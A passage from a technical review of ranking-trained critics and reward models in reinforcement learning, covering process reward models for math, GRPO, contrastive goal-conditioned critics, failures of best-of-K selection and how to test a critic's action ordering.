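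In later rounds, the search uses these scores as starting estimates and adds rollout results to them. The limits keep both on a similar scale, but the ranking loss doesn't put them in the same units. A Q of 0.6 from many rollouts means that 80% of them succeed, while a critic score of 0.6 doesn't correspond to any particular success rate.

To test the effect of training on pairs, Guan and colleagues also trained the same network on the same problems by regression on the Q estimates. The table gives the percentage of problems solved when each critic guided the search.

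| Benchmark | Regression on Q | High-low pairs |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 88.2 | 89.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 46.7 | 50.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 85.0 | 87.5 |
| Olympiad Bench | 62.9 | 65.3 |
| College Math | 57.6 | 59.0 |
| GSM8K | 94.6 | 95.0 |
| Gaokao 2023 | 79.5 | 80.5 |

Pairs did slightly better on all seven. The gains on AIME and AMC are one problem each, and the table compares only one trained critic of each kind. The training examples also differed. Regression used the estimate for every step in the selected solutions, while the pairs left out candidates with middling estimates. Some of the gain may therefore come from discarding uncertain labels, which regression could do too. In a smaller tree-search test, Lee and colleagues found differences that could easily be due to chance.

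### The same steps, two losses

A 2026 experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the loss function. People judged each step in the PRM800K dataset and labeled 73.1% of the steps correct, but only 14.2% of the complete solutions are correct. A classifier trained on such data can do well by accepting most steps. In one benchmark, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a leading process reward model, accepted 95% of correct steps but also 69% of wrong ones.

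Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, explain why accepting wrong answers does particular harm in best-of-N selection. Suppose a model gives each answer only a yes or a no, and the program picks one of the accepted answers at random. If a share p of all answers is right, and the model accepts every right answer and a share α of the wrong ones, then accuracy can't exceed

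p / [p + (1 − p)α],

however many answers the program samples. With p = 0.3, this limit is 46% at α = 0.5 and 81% at α = 0.1. Rejecting some right answers only means that the program needs more samples.

The Qwen model was then trained further, once with a pointwise loss and once with a logistic loss on pairs, using the same correct and wrong steps in both runs. The share of wrong steps it accepted fell from 69.3% to 67.3% with the pointwise loss and to 61.8% with the pairwise loss.

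However, the pairwise loss does not determine the overall level of the scores, and lowering every score would also reduce this share without improving their order. In a similar run with pairs, the share of correct steps that the model rejected rose from 4.3% to 7.1%. The sum of the two error rates still fell from 73.6 to 68.2 points, so the other error rate fell by more than the rejection rate rose. A more direct test would count how often a correct step outscores a wrong one. Agrawal and colleagues did this in a small simulation with two identical networks, where pairwise training was more accurate on close pairs.

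The full method, PRISM, adds many more pairs and orders them from easy to hard. It accepted only 47.1% of wrong steps but rejected 12.7% of correct ones. A pointwise model trained with the added data still accepted 67.0% of wrong steps, so the data alone did not produce the gain.

Each added pair treats a later step from the same solution as a wrong next step, so stating the root of an equation before simplifying the equation counts as an error. But a solution that skips ahead to a true statement may still have a high chance of reaching the right answer, so these pairs teach the model how a solution should proceed rather than the value of each step.

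Results on other tests were mixed. On ProcessBench, where a model has to find the first error in a solution, PRISM's F1 score rose slightly on one of four datasets and fell on the other three. Agrawal and colleagues also used PRISM as the reward for training a small language model. The trained model scored 42.5% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, compared with 31.2% when the original Qwen model was the reward. Using PRISM also raised accuracy by smaller amounts on two other benchmarks and lowered it by about a point or less on two more. On the last benchmark, accuracy was zero with either reward. These tests did not include a pointwise model trained on the same steps, so they don't show what ranking contributed.

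A ranking loss can also require more ordering than the labels provide. *HSRM* (2026) scores complete answers from a language model's internal activations. When trained with a pairwise logistic loss, it chose a correct answer from eight candidates on 85.9% of GSM8K problems, more often than when trained with pointwise cross-entropy or a listwise loss. The listwise loss requires a complete ranking, but the labels record only whether an answer is correct, so the loss has to put correct answers in an arbitrary order.

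Yes-or-no labels on steps have a similar limitation. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026) ranks steps that a verifier accepts above steps it rejects, but these comparisons do not show which accepted steps are more useful. Where complete solutions are available, the method adds a weak numerical target based on the number of steps left.

### A critic for search queries

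*Supervising the search process produces reliable and generalizable information-seeking agents* (Xiong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) also uses pairwise comparisons, to train a critic for agents that look up information. The state is a question plus all earlier queries and the documents they returned, and an action is either a new query or a final answer. GPT-4o ranked candidate actions in the same state, preferring useful queries that did not repeat earlier ones, and preferring an answer once the evidence was sufficient. The critic was trained on pairs from these rankings with a logistic loss. At each step, the agent then sampled ten actions and took the one the critic scored highest.

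This best-of-10 selection improved agents that search in several steps, on both general and medical questions. A critic trained on the behaviour of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model also raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on medical exam questions from 76.8% to 78.1%, a gain of about 17 of 1,273 questions. More candidates did not always help the Llama agent, whose accuracy on the same exam fell from 72.8% with 15 candidates to 71.2% with 20.

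Agents did better when the critic's labels came from GPT-4o's rankings than when they came from rollouts, scoring 57.9% versus 49.6% on one set of questions that require several searches. A language model can often answer from memory after a useless search, so a right final answer in a rollout is weak evidence that the query was good. These results support supervising each step, but they don't show that ranking is the best way to do it, because Xiong and colleagues did not train a pointwise critic on the same judgements.

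### Comparing answers without a critic

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) trains a language model on comparisons but has no learned value function. The model writes several answers to one prompt, and each answer gets a reward. In the form that *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) uses, the advantage of answer i is

A_i = (R_i − R̄) / σ,

where R̄ is the average reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation. The policy gradient then uses these advantages. If one of eight answers is right and earns 1, while the rest earn 0, the right answer gets an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38.

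GRPO shares its central step with difference learning. R_i − R̄ is the average difference between answer i's reward and the reward of each answer in the group, including itself, so any offset shared by all answers to the prompt cancels. The average reward, R̄, also serves as a rough estimate of the prompt's state value, which a critic would otherwise supply.

In GRPO, as in other policy-gradient methods, the spacing of the rewards matters as well as their order, but dividing by σ removes the overall size of the gaps. With only two answers, the advantages are 1 and −1 whether the rewards are 1 and 0 or 0.51 and 0.50. GRPO then uses only the order, so a tiny error in a learned reward can have as much influence as a real difference in quality.

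Unlike difference learning, GRPO doesn't fit a function that can score new states or actions, so it provides no such function for choosing among responses, guiding a search or computing bootstrapping targets. It also needs several responses to the same prompt. When only the final answer is rewarded, GRPO gives every part of a response the same advantage, so if a solution goes wrong in its fourth line, the update also discourages the three correct lines before it.

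A model learns nothing from a group of answers that all earn the same reward. *SEVA* (2026) reports this problem in a fact-checking agent trained with a reward of 1 or 0. By step 350, the standard deviation of the rewards had fallen to about 0.05, and learning had almost stopped. A reward that also graded the reasoning kept the rewards varied. It also changed how the answers ranked, giving 0.63 for good reasoning with a wrong verdict and only 0.28 for poor reasoning with a right verdict.

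A learned reward can fail in a similar way if it scores each answer separately. *RRC* (2026) found that a pointwise reward model often gave nearly certain verdicts, so its rewards differed little between answers of similar quality. *RRC* instead has the reward model compare the answers to a prompt with one another and computes each answer's reward from the results.

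## How do ranking-trained critics fail, and how can the ordering be tested?

A critic trained on the wrong comparison can rank very accurately and still choose bad actions. This can happen with contrastive critics, which are used by agents that are given a goal as well as a state, such as a position to reach in a maze. In *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022) use one network to encode a state and an action as a vector and another to encode a goal, and the score f(s,a,g) is the dot product of the two vectors. Training pairs each recorded state and action with a state that the agent reached later in the same episode, and also with unrelated states. A logistic loss raises the score of the real future state and lowers the scores of the unrelated ones.

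The critic therefore learns which goals fit an action, while best-of-K selection needs to know which action best serves a goal.

### Why the two orders should agree

Let p(g|s,a) be the discounted probability of being at g later, after taking action a in state s, and let p(g) be how common g is among all the goals in the data. With unlimited data and an unrestricted network, the loss is lowest at

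f(s,a,g) = log[p(g|s,a) / p(g)].

For a fixed goal, p(g) is the same for every action, so the score ranks actions by how likely they are to lead there. This probability is also the action value if the reward is for being at the goal. Suppose that p(g) is 0.02, and that p(g|s,a) is 0.2 for a direct move and 0.15 for a detour. The ideal scores are 2.30 and 2.01, which is the right order. (The values are those of the policy that collected the data, so a better policy might rank the actions differently.)

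Another common loss, InfoNCE, trains the critic to pick the right goal for an action from a whole batch. Adding 1 to the detour's score for every goal wouldn't change this loss, but it would put the detour first, at 3.01. Eysenbach and colleagues add a penalty that discourages such shifts. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2024) call this penalty essential in *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Algorithms and Research*. They also test a reversed version of InfoNCE, which trains the critic to pick the right state-action pair for each goal. Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues (2026) use this version in *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*. With it, any undetermined constant depends only on the goal and can't affect the choice of action, although most of the pairs in a batch still come from different states.

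A trained network only approximates the ideal scores. If it scores the direct move 0.2 too low and the detour 0.2 too high, their order reverses. But an unrelated goal might score −4.6, so the critic would still rank the right goal above it for both moves.

### A problem with known values

In *Goal Retrieval versus Action-Value Ordering* (July 2026), Singh tested whether this happens in practice. In the simplest test, an action a moves the agent on a plane from s to s + a, and the action's value is minus the remaining distance to the goal. Training actions are at most 0.40 long and test goals lie within 0.24 of the start, so the best action is always within the range of lengths covered in training. Each critic chose from the same pools of 256 candidate actions, 71% of which were longer than any training action.

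The raw critic uses the dot product as its score. The cosine critic divides the dot product by the lengths of the two vectors, which limits the score to between −1 and 1. This bounded score can't generally equal the log ratio above, so the theoretical guarantee doesn't cover it. The hybrid critic adds a TD loss during training but still selects by cosine score.

| Critic | Regret | Choices longer than any training action |
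|---|---|---|
| TD | 0.078 | 1% |
| Raw contrastive | 0.978 | 94% |
| Cosine contrastive | 0.644 | 60% |
| Hybrid | 0.856 | 78% |
| Random choice | 0.570 | 71% |

All three contrastive critics had higher average regret than random choice, although the cosine critic's regret varied so much between training runs that it may be no worse than random. The raw critic's actions ended so far from goals near the start that they must have averaged at least 0.74 in length, almost twice the longest training action.

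Some of the difference between the contrastive and TD critics comes from the labels. Half of the training actions point towards the recorded goal but have a random length, and the rest are random. If the goal is 0.1 away, a move of 0.4 towards it is as likely to appear in the data as a move of 0.1. Even an ideal contrastive critic would therefore learn which way to go but not how far, while the TD critic was trained on the distance itself. This casts doubt on Singh's argument that the failure comes from errors in the trained networks and that an ideal contrastive critic would order these candidates correctly.

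### Recognising goals and measuring progress

Singh then trained the critics on eight simulated robot and navigation tasks from *OGBench* (2024), a standard benchmark. The usual test of a contrastive critic is retrieval, which measures how often the critic scores a real future goal above an unrelated one. The raw and cosine critics scored between 0.96 and 1.00 on all eight tasks, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

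On the four navigation tasks, Singh also measured whether goals fewer steps away received higher scores. The table compares retrieval with Kendall's tau for this progress test.

| Task | Retrieval, raw | Retrieval, TD | Tau, raw | Tau, cosine | Tau, TD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | 0.967 | 0.889 | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.63 |
| AntMaze | 0.994 | 0.919 | 0.27 | −0.05 | 0.60 |
| HumanoidMaze | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.22 | −0.10 | 0.79 |
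| AntSoccer | 1.000 | 0.886 | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.49 |

The raw critic gets a higher retrieval score than the TD critic on every task but tracks progress much less well, so choosing a critic by retrieval score would favor the wrong one. Harder retrieval tests don't solve this. When the unrelated goals came from episodes that passed close to the same state, the raw critic still scored higher on PointMaze, with its score falling to 0.67 and the TD critic's to 0.51.

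The progress test isn't a direct test of action selection either, because it mixes different states and goals. The ideal contrastive score depends on how common each goal is, so even a perfect contrastive critic could do poorly on this test. The TD critic also has an advantage, because its training target falls as the number of steps to the goal grows.

### Choosing from the same actions

In the most relevant test, Singh fixed the state, the goal and a pool of 64 candidate actions, then estimated the actions' values with three separately trained value functions. Singh kept only the cases where the estimates differed clearly more between actions than between value functions. The estimates were reliable enough to use as a reference only in PointMaze, where Singh kept 688 of 1,500 cases.

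Normalised regret is the chosen action's regret divided by the average regret of the pool. It is 0 for the best action, 1 for an average one and above 1 for a worse one. For 102 cases, Singh also restored the simulator to the starting state, carried out each critic's chosen action and used the same policy to finish every episode. The last column shows the gain in discounted return over a random candidate.

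| Critic | Tau | Normalised regret | Gain in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.012 |
| Raw contrastive | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.007 |
| Cosine contrastive | 0.23 | 1.15 | about 0 |
| Hybrid | 0.37 | 0.76 | 0.005 |

The cosine critic's tau is positive, but its top choice is worse than an average candidate. The TD critic's results are near-perfect partly because the reference was trained by the same method.

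The differences in return are much smaller. With a discount factor of 0.99, a gain of 0.012 is roughly equivalent to reaching a goal in 48 steps instead of 50. The TD critic's lead over the raw critic was 0.005, and the 95% interval for that difference included zero. Its leads over the cosine and hybrid critics were 0.013 and 0.007, and both intervals were above zero. On AntMaze and HumanoidMaze, no critic was reliably better than random choice.

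One reason is that each critic chose only one action per episode, and the policy could recover from a poor choice. *Sample-Efficient Diffusion-based Reinforcement Learning with Critic Guidance* (2026) gives another reason selection may add little. Once a policy has settled on a narrow range of actions, its candidates are so similar that even the best is hardly better than a typical one.

### What caused the difference

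The raw and TD critics differ in training signal and network. The raw critic can combine the action and the goal only through a dot product, while the TD critic's network processes them together. Singh therefore trained all four combinations of training signal and network on PointMaze. The table gives tau, with normalised regret in brackets.

| Training signal | Dot product | Joint network |
|---|---|---|
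| Contrastive | 0.41 (0.66) | 0.46 (0.56) |
| TD | 0.70 (0.33) | 0.90 (0.04) |

Changing the training signal raised tau by 0.29 or 0.44, while changing the network raised it by only 0.05 or 0.20. TD training supplies graded targets, which record how good an action is and not only whether a goal fits it. A critic can learn both. In another test, a network with separate parts for retrieval and value kept its retrieval scores above 0.96 on the three mazes and tracked progress about as well as the TD critic.

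The study never trained a critic to rank actions by their values, so its results don't count against ranking losses in general. Contrastive critics can also still work well for control. In one AntMaze test in *OGBench*, contrastive reinforcement learning reached 95% success, compared with 71% for the method behind Singh's TD critic. Bortkiewicz and colleagues likewise found that contrastive reinforcement learning did better than the other methods they tested on most of their tasks. They used the critic to train a policy across many states instead of to pick the highest-scoring action from a large pool, which may make a few overrated actions less harmful.

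### Why more candidates can hurt

If a fraction p of the proposed actions are bad but the critic scores them above all others, it picks a bad action from a pool of K candidates with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. For p = 1%, this probability is 15% with 16 candidates, 47% with 64 and 92% with 256.

Adding candidates also makes better actions available, but this benefit grows slowly. Suppose the critic ranks ordinary candidates perfectly, their values average 5 with a standard deviation of 1, and the 1% of actions that are overrated have a value of 0. The chosen action then has an average value of 4.95 with one candidate, about 5.9 with eight, 3.9 with 64 and 0.6 with 256. Rescaling the scores can't help, because the same action still ranks first.

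Critics trained by regression have this problem too. *Adjoint Guidance Flow* (Kim, Jun and colleagues, 2026) used a TD critic to choose among a robot model's actions on four sets of simulated tasks. The model succeeded 75.0% of the time by itself but only 4.3% when the critic chose from four candidates. On one set of tasks, going from 4 to 16 candidates raised the chosen action's apparent lead over the pool average from 0.22 to 0.45, while success fell from 10.4% to 0.6%. A robot makes many choices per episode, so even small pools are risky. If 1% of actions are overrated, there is an 87% chance that at least one of 50 pools of four contains an overrated action.

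The same critic did not cause this harm when Kim and colleagues used it to make small corrections to the model's own actions, and the success rate was 76.2%. Liu and colleagues' method also keeps corrections close to familiar actions. *RankQ* instead trains the critic to score unfamiliar actions lower, which helps if an action's closeness to a successful one is a good guide to its value.

Another remedy is to discard candidates with unusually high scores. Park (2026), in *Lifted Bellman Linear Programming over Action Chunks for Steering VLA Policies*, tested a critic on 18 simulated kitchen tasks. The robot's policy succeeded on its own 49.7% of the time, and 51.9% when it took the highest-scoring of 16 candidates. Park then discarded every candidate whose score exceeded the upper quartile by more than half the distance between the quartiles. If the quartiles were −60 and −50, for example,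 the rule would discard scores above −45. Success rose to 59.2%, although the robot took the top-scoring candidate in only 19% of its decisions.

Even with the filter, adding too many candidates lowered success. When Park combined candidates from two policies, the success rate peaked at 75.8% with 16 candidates and fell to 67.2% with 64, below the 71.1% of the better policy alone. The filter also depends on the gaps between scores, which a loss that trains only the order of scores does not determine.

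### When the right order is not enough

Some decisions need more than the order of the actions in one state, even if the critic gets that order right.

- **Comparing across states.** Suppose two cold rooms share one portable heater. Heating the first room is worth 5 more than leaving it cold, and heating the second is worth 1 more. A critic that only ranks heating above not heating in each room can't determine where the heater should go. Contrastive scores have a similar problem across goals. A goal with p(g) = 0.02 that an action reaches with probability 0.2 scores 2.3, while one with p(g) = 0.001 that it reaches with probability 0.02 scores 3.0, although the agent is ten times less likely to get there.
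- **Deciding when to stop.** A program might keep generating solutions to a problem until one has at least a 90% chance of being right. The top-ranked solution could have a 95% chance or a 5% chance, so its rank doesn't tell the program whether to continue.
- **Weighing value against cost or risk.** The thermostat's high setting is worth 8 and its low setting 7. If high uses extra energy that costs 0.5, it is still the better choice, but if the energy costs 2, low is better. The same applies to risk. A 10% chance of damage that costs 20 has an expected cost of 2, which is worth accepting only if the action's advantage is larger than that.

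Scores from a logistic ranking loss are especially unsuitable for these decisions because, with error-free labels, the gaps between scores can keep growing during training. A separate output trained on returns can supply the missing values.

### How to test the order

A test of a critic for best-of-K selection should reproduce the choice that the agent will face:

1. Take test states from episodes that the critic never saw in training.
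2. In each state, draw a pool of candidates from the policy that the agent will use, and save the pool before scoring it.
3. Estimate each candidate's value with rollouts from the restored state, using the same policy every time.
4. Calculate Kendall's tau and regret within each pool, then average them over the states.
5. Examine the critic's highest-scoring actions separately, for several pool sizes.
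6. Repeat the test with a pointwise critic that has the same architecture, data and tuning, using several training runs of each.

Holding out single pairs would not be enough, because the other pairs from the same state may already imply the answer.

Rollouts are noisy, and taking the best of many noisy estimates makes regret look too large. If 64 candidates are equally good and each estimate has a standard error of 0.05, the apparent best will look about 0.12 better than average. New rollouts for the apparent best action and the critic's choice remove this bias, but a standard error of 0.05 takes about 100 rollouts per candidate if half of them succeed. Learned reference values need fewer rollouts, but in Singh's study they were reliable enough on only one task.

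Leaving out states where the candidates are too close to separate also makes a critic look better. In one PointMaze training run, the TD critic's tau was 0.91 on the clear cases and 0.83 on all states, while the raw critic's was 0.40 on the clear cases and 0.34 on all states. Researchers should report tau both with and without the close cases.

Regret needs a baseline, and *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a random choice from the same pool of proposed actions. Comparing the critic's choice with a random one shows whether the critic adds anything to the policy that proposed them.

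The highest-scoring actions need a separate check because they barely affect tau. A critic that orders 63 of 64 candidates perfectly but puts the worst one first still has a tau of 0.94. The clearest warning sign is a selected action whose score rises with pool size while its true value falls. This is easy to check by selecting from the first 4, 16 and 64 candidates of each saved pool.

Comparing the ranking-trained critic with the matched pointwise critic shows whether the ranking loss itself helped. If that loss compares actions only within a state, the pointwise critic should also get a free constant for each training state.

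Finally, the agent should run complete episodes with each critic, because errors too small to detect after one action may add up over hundreds. Using the same starting states for both critics reduces noise in the comparison.
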